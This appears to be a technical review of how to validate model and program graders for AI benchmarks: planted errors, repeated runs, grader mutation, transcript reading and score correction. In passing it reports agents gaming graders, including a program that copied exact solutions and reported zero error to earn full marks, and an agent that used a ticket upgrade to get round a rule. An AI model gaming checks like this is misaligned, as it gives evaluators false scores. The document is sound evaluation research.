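| Verdict-changing | "I have refunded $40 for order 118 to the card you paid with." | "I have refunded $40 for order 118 to your store account." | Fail |
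| Verdict-preserving | "I have refunded $40 for order 118 to the card you paid with." | "Good news! The $40 you paid for order 118 has gone back to the card you used." | Pass |

A test needs both planted errors and acceptable paraphrases, because a grader that fails any departure from the reference wording would catch every planted error, and one that passes everything would accept every paraphrase.

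The grading criteria determine which edits preserve the verdict. Hassell and colleagues offer 16 edits that preserve it, including changes in tone and small typos, and 7 that should lower the grade, such as removing the last part of an answer. When they tested a grader of chat conversations from MT-Bench, the model that planned the test left out changes in length because the rubric rewarded depth. Likewise, if the shop limited confirmations to 20 words, padding a message could turn a pass into a fail.

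A grader can do well on harmless edits, which should not change its grade, and badly on planted flaws, or the reverse. On MT-Bench, Gemma 3 4B was the steadiest of the three graders, with less than 3% of harmless edits changing its grade, but it caught only about half of the planted flaws. DeepSeek-V4-Flash caught about two thirds of the flaws, but 12% of the harmless edits changed its grade. Its steadiness also depended on the task, and on GSM8K it was the steadiest of the three.

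### Verdicts that change without an edit

If a grader changes its verdict after an answer is edited, that is evidence of the edit's effect only if the grader would have given the unedited answer the same verdict again. The MCP-Atlas judge that Zhang and colleagues tested changed its verdict on identical input in 72 of 500 tasks, so the new wording may not have caused its 47 rejections of correct paraphrases.

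Evaluators can measure this noise by grading each original several times. Hassell and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its MT-Bench grade by more than a point in 4.0% of repeated runs, but in 15.9% of runs where they had only reordered the rubric's criteria. One conversation's grade fell from 9.5 to 2.0 out of 10. A grader that is consistent on repeated runs can still be sensitive to harmless edits. When Gemma 3 4B had to choose the better of two answers from search agents, it changed its choice at most 0.4% of the time on identical input, but 14% to 16% of the time after harmless edits.

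*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why this baseline matters. It describes a tool from the research organisation RAND that rewrites answers so that the correct label flips, and also makes harmless changes to layout, wording and length. The team tested four models as judges. On FORTRESS, a benchmark of dangerous requests, the judges gave the right verdict on 83% of exact duplicates but 50% of the flipped answers, although each test had only about ten items.

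They also conclude, on weaker evidence, that changes in layout disrupt grading more than paraphrases do. On student essays graded from 1 to 6, the judges gave the expected grade to between 35% and 52.5% of essays with altered spacing or indentation, but also to only 37.5% of exact duplicates. The spacing can't explain the low scores, because the judges were already bad at predicting the grade.

### One error in a medical answer

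Farrow and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, testing three medical benchmarks in which a language model grades answers against a rubric. In HealthBench, for instance, physicians wrote a list of criteria for each conversation, with each criterion worth between −10 and 10 points. A model marks which criteria an answer meets, and the points for those criteria determine the answer's score.

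OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers. Two models then decided which of 13 types of error could fit each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication (a reason not to give the patient the treatment). If they agreed, a third model planted one such error and left the rest of the answer unchanged. The benchmark's usual grader scored both versions against the same rubric.

| Benchmark | Pairs | Original scored higher | Same score | Version with the error scored higher |
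|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% |

The most common change in score was therefore zero. Even the 31.1% for HealthBench may overstate how often the error itself moved the score the right way. The score moved the wrong way in 11.2% of pairs. If chance moves scores up as often as down, it probably moved a similar share the right way, which would leave about 20% where the error made the difference.

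Twelve reviewers, including five doctors and four medical students, judged whether the planted errors could affect the patient's diagnosis or management. Two reviewers checked each of 117 HealthBench pairs, and they answered yes in 80.3% of the 234 reviews. In one pair, the planting model had replaced acetaminophen and ibuprofen with aspirin in advice about a child's ear infection. Both reviewers objected, and one pointed out that aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness, in children.

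Some of the errors the reviewers took most seriously were among those the rubrics caught least often. Every reviewer of a wrong dose or a wrong numerical threshold said it could change the patient's care. But the original answer scored higher than the altered one in only 19.9% of HealthBench pairs with a wrong dose and 15.8% of those with a wrong threshold, compared with 72.8% of pairs where the altered answer told a patient who needed medical attention to wait.

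The ties seem to come mostly from the rubrics. A physician who writes criteria in advance can foresee that an answer should send the patient to hospital, but not every number it might contain. If no criterion mentions the dose, a grader that follows the rubric has no basis for deducting points for a wrong one. HealthBench Professional, which had the most ties, has only about two criteria per question, compared with more than eleven in HealthBench. Farrow and colleagues also tried two other graders, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2, on HealthBench, and a tie was still the most common result.

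Adding criteria for known types of error helps. A criterion about invented evidence caught 90.6% of the fabricated studies, although it also flagged real ones, especially those published after the grader's training data ended. The team then tried a different approach on 380 tied pairs, using a program that splits an answer into claims and searches for evidence on each. The program selected the planted error as a claim to check in 88.7% of pairs and found it unsupported in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the planted errors overall. But it also flagged at least one claim in 55.3% of the original answers, which a test using only the altered answers would have missed. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of these flags may be correct.

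For order 118, the equivalent remedy is to have the grader compare the amount, order number and destination in the closing message with the refund record. A criterion such as "the message is accurate and helpful" leaves the grader to work out which facts to check.

### When the criterion covers the error

Missing criteria can't explain the result of Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*. They took one criterion from each of 500 HealthBench conversations and had a model write an answer that met it and another that violated it. A second model judged both answers against that one criterion. In the 493 valid pairs:

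- 186 verdicts (37.7%) changed in the right direction;
- 88 (17.8%) changed in the wrong direction;
- 219 (44.4%) did not change, with about as many double passes as double fails.

A judge that graded each answer by coin toss would get both right in 25% of pairs, so 37.7% is poor but better than chance. Of the individual answers, the judge passed 59% of those meant to meet the criterion and failed 60% of those meant to violate it.

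The result is weak evidence about current graders. Qwen2.5-7B judged answers written by Mistral-7B, and both models are small and now old. Mistral also wrote each answer separately instead of planting one error in a copy, and it may have failed to write what it was asked for. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs by hand but acknowledge that faulty answers may have contributed to the result.

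They also reversed the criterion while keeping the answer the same. The judge's verdict reversed in only 16.8% of cases with answers by Gemma and 32.2% with answers by Llama. The judge usually failed the answer under both versions. This can be correct, because an answer can fail two opposite requirements. If one criterion requires the agent to recommend ibuprofen and the other requires it to advise against ibuprofen, an answer that never mentions the drug fails both. Evaluators who reverse criteria should make sure that every answer meets exactly one version.

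### Are planted errors a fair test?

Planted errors may differ from those that models make. A wrong dose in an otherwise excellent answer might stand out, or the quality of the rest might disguise it, so planting errors could make a grader look better or worse than it is. Farrow and colleagues accept that their planted errors are less representative than natural ones. They based the 13 types on failures reported in earlier studies and revised them with a panel of clinicians, so the types are realistic, but their frequency and wording may not be.

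The quality of the original answers also affects the result. With the same planting model and benchmark, the paired AUROC was 0.61 for answers by o3 and 0.66 for answers by OpenBioLLM-70B, a much weaker model. A detection rate therefore depends on the grader, the rubric and the set of answers, so an evaluator should plant errors in answers like those the grader will score.

In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) make planted errors more natural by putting them in the source material instead of the answer. In one case, the sources reported that attendance at US women's professional basketball games rose by 48% after Caitlin Clark's debut, and a model changed the figure to 35% wherever it appeared. GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each answered a question from the altered sources, and then all three judged the answers against the original sources. The wrong figure was therefore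 part of an answer that a model had written in the ordinary way.

The judges flagged 84.6% of the answers that repeated only the planted claim, and 66.7% of those that gave both the planted and the original claim. They were no more lenient towards answers by their own model, as the difference of 0.5 percentage points could easily be chance. These results are much better than those on the medical rubrics, probably because the judges had the relevant passages and were told to look for any factual error. However, the method wastes many answers, because only 49% of the 897 repeated the planted claim as fact and another 6% gave both versions. The rest refused, noticed a conflict or left the claim out.

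Evaluators can also test a grader on mistakes that nobody planted, if they have another way to identify them. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) did this with 777 spreadsheets that three recent models had produced for 259 tasks, and counted a spreadsheet as wrong if fewer than 80% of the relevant cells matched a reference workbook. Its method uses attempts at the task to help write a rubric. For example, if one attempt computes totals with live formulas and another pastes in fixed numbers, the rubric may need a criterion about formulas.

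| | Plain rubric | RubricCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong spreadsheets that the grader passed (of 312) | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Spreadsheets accepted by the benchmark that the grader failed (of 190) | 2.6% | 0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol applied both rubrics, and even with the better one it passed more than a quarter of the wrong spreadsheets. Some of these passes may be correct, because reviewing agents found errors in the reference workbooks of 11 of the 19 tasks they audited. The comparison also doesn't show that studying attempts helped, since the RubricCraft generator had seen how the reference workbook differed from the original file and the plain generator had not. In a check on one model's spreadsheets, the first drafts of the RubricCraft rubrics did about as well as the final ones.

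Grading accuracy also depends on the information the grader receives. The submitted files contained formulas without their computed values, so Hasanbeig and colleagues recalculated the formulas before grading. With the RubricCraft rubrics, the grader passed 43% to 52% of one model's wrong spreadsheets without this step and 30% to 35% with it.

### When the planting fails

The other objection is that the model may not plant the error at all, or may plant something harmless. If a share $f$ of the altered answers are still correct, the measured detection rate is

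$$d_{\text{measured}}=(1-f)\,d+f\,r$$

where $d$ is the grader's true detection rate and $r$ is its false rejection rate. A grader that catches 90% of real errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers would appear to catch only 73% if a fifth of the plants had failed.

This can't account for the medical results. A reviewer considered about a fifth of the planted errors harmless. Even if all of those were failed plants, a perfect grader would still prefer the original in about 80% of HealthBench pairs, and the observed figure was 31.1%.

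In other experiments, the choice of model used to plant the errors matters more. When Hassell and colleagues switched planting models, the detection rate changed by an average of 7.5 percentage points, while the rate at which harmless edits changed the verdict moved by 0.5 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GSM8K, the detection rate rose from 48.6% to 67.6%. Farrow and colleagues got nearly identical results with three planting models (paired AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.61), perhaps because they put tighter limits on each edit.

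All these teams except Hasanbeig and colleagues, who planted nothing, checked their altered material before using it:

- Farrow and colleagues had a program confirm that each edit stayed within set limits and matched the changes that the planting model declared. A language model then checked that the error was present, could affect the patient's care and read naturally. A failed answer got one more attempt.
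- Selvam and Ghosh required each change to pass five tests, for example that it would alter the answer to the question and that no trace of the original fact remained. Of 300 changes, 275 passed.
- Hassell and colleagues used a separate model to reject edits that didn't do what they were supposed to.
- Dev and colleagues had people accept, correct or reject each item. When they used GPT-4o to plant violations in 16 transcripts of agents, people had to correct 14 of them, mainly because the model's safety training got in the way.

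A language model that checks for planted errors is itself a grader and may miss the same errors as the grader being tested, so a person should read at least a sample of what it checks. For simple facts, a program can plant the errors, which avoids most of this problem because there is no doubt about what changed. In the closing message of order 118, for example, the program could replace "$40" with "$45" or "118" with "119".

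### Calibrating a grader against people

Planted errors don't replace human judgement because, as Hassell and colleagues point out, a grader can respond sensibly to every edit and still apply the wrong standard. To *calibrate* a model grader, people who know the work grade a sample of ordinary submissions, and the evaluator adjusts the grader's instructions until its verdicts match theirs. The final comparison needs fresh submissions, because instructions tuned on one set may fit only that set.

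Human reviewers have to agree with each other before their judgments can be used to test a grader, because no grader can match two reviewers who disagree. In the medical review, the two reviewers agreed on 84% of pairs where the planted error was a wrong fact, a wrong instruction or a missing step, but on only 36% where it was an invented citation, excessive confidence, an additional diagnosis or unnecessary urgency. One invented citation, for example, supported a correct figure about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought the citation would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to have the operation.

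People should also review cases where the grader disagrees with the label, as they should with altered submissions for program graders. Selvam and Ghosh counted a grader's flag as a false alarm if the answer had avoided the planted claim. A reviewer then read 25 of these apparent false alarms and found that 22 pointed to real errors of another kind, 2 came from wrong labels and 1 was unclear. One answer, for example, credited the US financial regulator with an accounting rule that a different body had issued. An evaluator who trusted the labels might have adjusted the graders until they stopped reporting such errors.

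## Checks a grader must pass before its scores are used

*Validating* a grader means running it on submissions whose correctness someone has established independently, to learn what errors it makes before anyone relies on its scores.

Debugging makes a grader run and return the verdicts its author intended, but the grader can still be wrong. Yin and colleagues traced how GPT-6 Astra wrote the Django grader that refused any patch to a file named `__init__.py`. The model fixed how the grader launched other programs, formatted its test patches and reset the environment, until its correct patch passed and its wrong one failed, but these fixes left the unjustified rule in place.

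Agreement with an earlier grader doesn't validate a new one either, because the earlier grader may be wrong. If the shop's old refund grader ignores the identity check and a new one enforces it, the two will disagree about every submission that skips the check. Zhang and colleagues admit this weakness in their own results. Where an official grader is too lenient, a generated grader that is correctly stricter scores lower.

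### The procedure in order

Zhang and colleagues put each official grader through up to five "gates" before they use its verdicts, and Yin and colleagues apply six checks. The two lists overlap, and most of the checks can be combined into one procedure.

| Step | Fault that it catches |
|---|---|
| 1. Run the reference solution, which must pass | An impossible task, a broken environment, a grader that rejects everything |
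| 2. Run a no-op, which must fail | A grader that treats missing evidence as success |
| 3. Run acceptable alternatives, which must pass | A requirement that the task doesn't contain |
| 4. Run near misses, which must fail | A missing or weak check |
| 5. Swap in three trivial graders (accept everything, reject everything, accept only the reference solution), each of which must make a mistake | A one-sided set of test submissions |
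| 6. Delete each check from the grader in turn, which must change some verdict | A check that does nothing, or one that the submissions never test on its own |
| 7. Repeat every run from the same starting state, which must give the same verdict | An unstable grader or environment |
| 8. Examine by hand every verdict that contradicts its label | Wrong labels, as well as faults in the grader |

Running the steps in order saves work. A grader that rejects everything will also reject every near miss, so passing step 4 means little until the grader has passed step 1.

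A failure at step 1 may not be the grader's fault. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, the reference solution failed the task's own tests in Zhang and colleagues' environment on 22 of 66 tasks and produced no verdict on 10 more, and one environment didn't build. They call these *staging failures* and exclude the tasks without counting them as defective. That is fair to the benchmark's developers, but it removed half of the tasks, and the remaining ones may be easier to run. For someone who wants to use the scores, a failed attempt at a task is uninformative until the reference solution passes, whoever is at fault.

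Step 5 tests the set of submissions rather than the grader. If a grader that accepts only the reference solution gets every verdict right, the set contains no acceptable alternatives, so it can't show whether the real grader is too strict. Only Yin and colleagues include this exact-match grader. Zhang and colleagues require only that the official grader accept some submissions and reject others. Their SWE-bench set meets that condition, although the only correct submission in it is the developers' patch.

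Yin and colleagues also check that no two submissions with opposite labels look identical to the grader. This check is worth doing before step 1. For example, if a refund grader receives only the orders and payments, a correct run that included the identity check looks the same as an incorrect run that skipped it. No grader could judge both correctly from that evidence, so the evaluator has to supply more, such as the transcript.

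Step 7 matters even for graders that are ordinary programs. The verdicts on two of 140 SWE-bench tasks changed between Zhang and colleagues' runs, and one Terminal-Bench task gave Yin and colleagues opposite verdicts on the same submission. Three runs, the number that Zhang and colleagues use, can easily miss mild instability. If a grader returns its less common verdict on a submission with probability $q$, and the runs are independent, three runs agree with probability

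$$(1-q)^3+q^3$$

which is 0.73 when $q=0.1$. With ten equally unstable submissions, the chance that none of them reveals the problem falls to about 4%, so it makes sense to repeat the whole set and not just the reference solution. A program that only computes a result from saved files doesn't need repeated runs, but a language-model grader does.

### Deleting the grader's own checks

Step 6 is *grader mutation*, which alters the grader to test whether grading the submissions reveals the change. Ordinary mutation testing instead checks whether the grader detects alterations to a correct submission.

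An example refund grader checks for the right refund, an identity check before it, and a confirmation after it. The table shows the verdicts of the full grader and of three copies, each with one check deleted, on the evaluator's five test submissions.

| Submission | Full grader | No refund check | No identity check | No confirmation check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
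| No-op | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Refund of $39, otherwise correct | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Confirmation missing | Fail | Fail | Fail | **Pass** |
| Identity check and confirmation missing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The full grader judges all five submissions correctly, but it would give the same verdicts without its identity check. These submissions therefore don't test whether the grader checks identity. The last one omits the identity check, but it would fail anyway because it also lacks the confirmation. The evaluator needs a sixth submission that omits only the identity check.

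If the full grader fails the sixth submission and the reduced one passes it, the grader was working and the set was missing a case. If the full grader passes it too, the identity check never worked, perhaps because it looks for a record under the wrong name and treats finding nothing as success. If the submission can't be produced because the shop's refund tool blocks payment until the customer's identity has been checked, the grader's identity check is redundant.

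Yin and colleagues made 1,410 such changes to the graders of their 222 tasks. For τ²-bench they altered the checks on messages, the database and the agent's actions. For SWE-bench they altered five checks, including those for missing tests and empty reports. They counted a change as noticed only if both versions of the grader returned valid but different verdicts on the same submission, so a crash didn't count. The test submissions exposed every change. In some separate examples another check hid the deletion, as the confirmation check does in the last row of the table. In those cases they made the same extra change to both versions to remove the interference, and they count the result only as conditional evidence.

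If deleting a check changes a verdict, the check affects grading, but it may still be wrong. For example, if the grader required the string "$40", deleting that rule would change a verdict by letting through a correct message that says "forty dollars". Deleting checks also can't reveal that one is missing. The refund grader above doesn't check for changes to other records, and only a submission that makes such a change, for example to the customer's address, would reveal this.

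### What screening removed

Yin and colleagues discarded 45 tasks, 17% of their initial set. Thirty-five had the same fault, because Terminal-Bench's shared code counted skipped tests as passes. Five others came from BFCL, a benchmark of tool calls, where the answer key contradicted the task's rules on whether an agent may omit an argument that has a default value.

The 45 tasks therefore contain far fewer than 45 separate mistakes. An evaluator should test shared code first, since one fault there can spoil a whole benchmark. Yin and colleagues dropped the affected tasks, but a benchmark's owner could repair the code and keep the tasks.

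Tasks that pass screening can still have faulty graders. Zhang and colleagues call their certification necessary but not sufficient, because it shows only that a grader can tell apart the submissions they built, and an agent may produce different ones.

*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) is an engineering benchmark of 1,301 tasks in professional design and simulation software. Its release audit shows how much an audit's result depends on which submissions the auditors try. Task authors labelled the test submissions before running the graders, and a second annotator reviewed the labels without relying on the graders' output.

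| Test submissions | Number | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly sampled reference solutions | 96 | 96 |
| Alternatives that use a different simulation program | 80 | 80 |
| Alternative designs for a lightweight part | 5 | 5 |
| Empty deliveries | 21 | 0 |
| Reports that state results without the files behind them | 21 | 0 |

The published audit reports no errors, but this result is weaker than it looks. The 96 reference solutions passed "after review and repair", and Gao and colleagues don't say how many failed at first, which would have been the best guide to faults in the other 1,205 tasks. The 85 alternatives are good evidence that the graders accept other solutions, at least for the two kinds of task they come from. The 42 rejected submissions are crude. A grader that checked only whether the right files exist would reject all of them, but would accept a part with a hole in the wrong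 place. Gao and colleagues write that they tested each grader on intentionally flawed work, but the published audit includes no near misses.

### Reading real attempts

Test submissions contain only the mistakes and alternatives that somebody thought of, so evaluators also need to read transcripts of what agents do. Anthropic doesn't take scores at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts. For each failure, the reader checks whether the agent made a mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution.

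Transcripts from tasks with a pass rate of zero are good ones to read first, since a zero often means that the task is broken. In EngiWorld, all seven models scored zero on 129 of the 306 tasks they attempted. Each task had only seven runs, and some of the tasks are surely just hard. The worst group requires agents to pass files between several programs, and all seven models failed 22 of its 24 tasks. Gao and colleagues reran four of these tasks with the same engineering goal but without prescribed programs or intermediate files. The models succeeded in 13 of 28 runs, compared with none before.

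Gao and colleagues conclude that the handovers between programs are the main obstacle. But overly strict checks on the intermediate files would produce the same pattern, and the two explanations can be told apart only by reading the transcripts. Most of the four failures they examined in detail look fair. In one, the drawing lost its scale on import. In another, the agent gave a column in a data file the wrong name, which is a fair failure only if the agent could have known the right one.

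*FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most thorough reading of this kind. It is a benchmark of 56 research tasks that physicists built from their own work. Programs check the agent's numbers, and an AI reviewer grades its paper and transcript against a rubric. GPT-6 Astra attempted each task three times. The physicist who wrote the task explained what went wrong in each run, and a second team checked the explanations against the transcripts and files.

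Of the 168 runs, 25 had passed, and the review found that 9 of the 143 failures should have been passes. Eight of these errors came from faults in the tasks or their criteria and one from the grading itself. One task required a calculation on a grid too large to run. In another case, the software that reads text from PDFs dropped the minus sign from a correct energy. Correcting the nine errors raises the pass rate from 14.9% to 20.2%. They are only 6% of the failures, but 26% of the 34 runs that deserved to pass, assuming that all 25 original passes were sound. You and colleagues then repaired the tasks, reran or regraded the affected attempts, and measured a pass rate of 19.6%, close to the corrected figure.

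A second AI reviewer would probably have missed most of these errors, because eight of the nine were in the tasks, which a new reviewer would assume were correct. You et al. regraded earlier runs with Claude Opus 5.5 and got the same result for almost all of GPT-6 Astra's runs.

They also applied step 1 to a rubric by having the AI reviewer grade the physicists' own papers and manuscripts for 33 of the tasks. The average score was 96.2%. Although a low score would have been alarming, this one is only mildly reassuring because the same people wrote the papers and the rubrics.

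### Signals that the grader is at fault

It is easy to blame the agent for a failure. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, gave agents software that no longer runs to restore, and specifications of engineering programs to build from scratch. They logged 28 defects in their own graders, including 24 that rejected correct work and 2 that accepted wrong work. In all but one case they had first blamed the model. Several signals changed their minds:

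- **Agents agree with each other but not with the reference.** Three models produced identical foreign-currency figures that contradicted the expected ones. The reference program used a scale factor that the specification never defined.
- **An agent fails in the same way at every setting.** Claude Opus 5 scored 29 out of 31 on a drawing program at five levels of reasoning effort. Both missing points were grader defects.
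- **The prescribed method can't reach the threshold.** The team solved every case by the method that the specification told agents to use, and recorded the error. Four tolerances turned out to be tighter than the method could achieve.

Running the reference solution can miss such faults if the same program produced the expected answers, because its output will match them even when they are wrong. One timing error in a simulated industrial controller went unnoticed until three models produced identical logs that ran one cycle ahead of the reference. Liu and colleagues recommend keeping at least one test whose answer a person has worked out by hand.

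Agreement among agents is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that the reference is wrong. In one case, four agents agreed on a different area, but the reference was right. The code that generated the answer repaired a polygon whose sides crossed, while the grading code did not, so the two measured different areas. Models can also agree because they make the same mistake.

Both false acceptances came from the way the graders counted evidence. In the first, some criteria required success on 90% of the cases, so an agent could get full marks with 12 of 13 circuits even when the grader had proved the thirteenth wrong. The second was in a test of fluid-flow simulation. A 134-line program simulated nothing, but copied exact solutions printed in the specification and reported zero for an error measure. It originally failed, but got full marks after Liu and colleagues renamed one of its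 outputs. The grader used the reported error when it should have recomputed it from the program's results. A refund grader would make the same mistake if it took the refund amount from the agent's closing message.

Liu and colleagues withdrew an earlier claim that these scores showed the models had written real solvers. The three strongest models did write them, but the test didn't require it.

### Each audit finds the errors it looks for

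Audits of different kinds disagree about which way graders err.

| Audit | Where the auditors looked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | Real runs, to explain the failures | 9 correct runs failed |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly results that looked like model failures | 24 defects that reject correct work, 2 that accept wrong work |
| Zhang and colleagues, τ²-bench | Near misses, no-ops and harmless variations | 57 of 146 graders too lenient, none too strict |
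| Zhang and colleagues, Agents' Last Exam | The graders' code | 91 suspected faults too lenient, 29 too strict |

The method explains much of this, because people investigate failures, and that is where false rejections show up. A false acceptance stays hidden unless someone already knows that the work is wrong. You et al. have a label for correct work that failed through a fault in the task, but none for wrong work that passed, so their review says little about whether the 25 passes were deserved. OpenAI's audit of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model often failed has the same limitation. Planted errors can't reveal false rejections, since a grader that rejects everything will catch them all.

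The difference between the graders may also be real. Zhang and colleagues looked for strictness in τ²-bench and found none, but the harmless variations they tested only added to the reference solution. Those variations wouldn't show whether the grader rejects a different way of reaching the same result.

An evaluator who wants to measure both error rates has to test the grader on acceptable alternatives as well as near misses, and review a random sample of passes as well as failures. The auditor needs testing too. Before using an AI agent to search grading code for faults, Zhang and colleagues gave it one grader written to be correct and one with a planted defect. The agent reported nothing in the first and found the defect in the second. This control was sensible but very small, and the agent later reported hundreds of faults that were rejected on review.

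### When to validate again

Validation applies to one version of the grader, the task and the environment, so changing any of them means repeating it. Replacing the model behind a language-model grader creates a new grader, even if the instructions stay the same. When You and colleagues tried Claude Opus 5.5 as the reviewer, it was more lenient towards models of its own family than their usual reviewer was, so switching could have changed the ranking.

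A new agent is a reason to check the grader again, even when nothing else has changed, because it may find solutions or loopholes that earlier agents didn't. For example, one agent used a ticket upgrade to get round the airline's ban on changing tickets. A sudden jump in scores or a long plateau is a good time to read transcripts. Anthropic recommends giving each suite a clear owner, since this work is ongoing.

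After a repair, Liu and colleagues regrade the saved submissions if the specification is unchanged, and run the agents again if the repair added information to it. Suppose the refund grader no longer requires "$40". Regrading is enough because the agents' instructions haven't changed. If the shop instead tells agents to confirm refunds by email, the agents have to be run again, because they didn't know about that rule in their earlier attempts.

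Regrading is possible only if the evaluator has kept the submissions and knows which version of the grader produced each verdict, which is one of Yin and colleagues' six checks. The settings of each run also need checking. Liu and colleagues discovered that one provider had silently ignored their limit on output length, and they had to use new runs for nine of that model's thirteen results.

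## How grader errors change scores and rankings

Even a grader that has passed all these checks will make some errors. Their effect on a score depends on how often the grader makes each kind of error and on how good the system is.

### The observed pass rate

Let $p$ be a system's true success rate, $a$ the share of correct work that the grader accepts (its sensitivity) and $f$ the share of wrong work that it accepts (its false acceptance rate). Of all submissions, a share $pa$ are correct and accepted, and a share $(1-p)f$ are wrong and accepted. The observed pass rate is the sum:

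$$q=pa+(1-p)f$$

Suppose a refund grader accepts 90% of correct work and 20% of wrong work, and two agents attempt the same tasks.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 60% | 80% | 20 points |
| Correct and accepted | 54% | 72% | |
| Wrong and accepted | 8% | 4% | |
| Observed pass rate | 62% | 76% | 14 points |

Agent A's score is only two points too high, yet the grader misjudged 14% of its submissions. It failed 6% that were correct and passed 8% that were wrong, so the errors nearly cancelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the success rate at which they cancel exactly:

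$$p=\frac{f}{f+(1-a)}$$

The refund grader's score is correct only when the true success rate is 67%. It overstates lower rates and understates higher ones. A team that compared Agent A's score with human grading might conclude that the grader was accurate, and then be puzzled when a much better version scored only a little higher.

The gap shrinks because the formula multiplies it by $a-f$, which is 0.7 here. A smaller gap is harder to distinguish from sampling error, so the comparison needs about twice as many tasks.

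If both agents face the same error rates and $a$ is greater than $f$, the better agent still has the higher expected score. Unequal rates can reverse the order. Suppose Agent B often uses a permitted way of verifying customers that the grader's author overlooked, so the grader accepts only 70% of its correct work. Its pass rate is then $0.8\times0.7+0.2\times0.2=0.60$, below Agent A's 62%. Agent B ranks below Agent A whenever the grader accepts less than 72.5% of Agent B's correct work.

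False acceptances have changed the order on real leaderboards, and a few can be enough when scores are close. *UTBoost* (2025) describes new tests and a corrected log reader for SWE-bench, which exposed 169 wrongly accepted patches in SWE-bench Verified and changed 11 of 45 rankings. Amazon's agent had led with 275 of the 500 tasks (55%), ahead of another agent, devlo, with 271 (54.2%). Removing seven wrongly accepted patches from Amazon's total and three from devlo's left them tied at 268.

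The stricter tests in *SWE-ABS* (2026) reject 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed. The leading system fell to fifth place. Some of the new tests were too narrow, and the team had to repair them on 53 tasks.

### Correcting the score

If the evaluator knows both error rates, rearranging the formula recovers the true success rate:

$$p=\frac{q-f}{a-f}$$

For Agent B's original score, this gives $(0.76-0.20)/0.70=0.80$. Statisticians call this formula the *Rogan–Gladen estimator*, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model graders, and both *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describe it alongside newer methods.

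The correction requires a grader that accepts correct work more often than wrong work. It also requires good estimates of $a$ and $f$ from submissions with known labels, and those rates must hold for the submissions in the evaluation. The labelled set can contain a different proportion of correct work than the evaluation does, so evaluators can make half of it wrong on purpose, as they often do.

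Estimating $a$ and $f$ adds uncertainty. With $n$ graded submissions, $m_1$ labelled correct ones and $m_0$ labelled wrong ones, the standard error is approximately

$$\text{SE}=\frac{1}{a-f}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{p^2a(1-a)}{m_1}+\frac{(1-p)^2f(1-f)}{m_0}}$$

Suppose Agent B's raw score of 76% comes from 500 tasks, and the evaluator measured the grader's error rates on 100 correct and 100 wrong submissions. The standard error is 1.9 points for the raw score but 4.5 points for the corrected score of 80%, which gives the corrected score a 95% interval from about 71% to 89%. Adding tasks would narrow this interval only slightly, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of labelled submissions used to estimate the error rates.

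If experts graded 200 of the agent's ordinary submissions and the evaluator simply reported the share that was correct, the standard error would be 2.8 points. The correction therefore makes sense only if the grader is better than this one, or if labels are cheap or reusable. Lee and colleagues compared seven language-model graders with human grading on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. For the same number of human labels, human grading alone was more precise in every case. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, the corrected grader did better.

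The estimate is too imprecise to use when $a$ is close to $f$. If the grader accepts 55% of correct work and 45% of wrong work, dividing by the difference, 0.10, turns a 2-point error in the pass rate into a 20-point error in the estimate. If the two rates are equal, every system has the same pass rate, which therefore can't be used to estimate how much of a system's work is correct.

Estimates also fall below zero whenever the observed rate is lower than $f$. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a classifier that detects similar pairs of items from different reviewers, and sets negative estimates to zero. The classifier wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs, or 3.2%, but with a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. When similar pairs are rare, the corrected figure depends heavily on those three errors.

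### Using one correction for two systems

Evaluators often measure a grader's error rates once and reuse them for every system. In the example where the grader accepts only 70% of Agent B's correct work, the usual correction would change Agent B's raw score from 60% to 57% and Agent A's from 62% to 60%. This would widen Agent A's lead from 2 points to about 3, even though Agent B is actually 20 points better.

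*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this effect in real data. Mistral Large graded biology answers by two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. The difference $a-f$ was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, so the grader barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen (percentage points) | 95% interval |
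|---|---|---|
| True labels | +4.8 | |
| Raw grader scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

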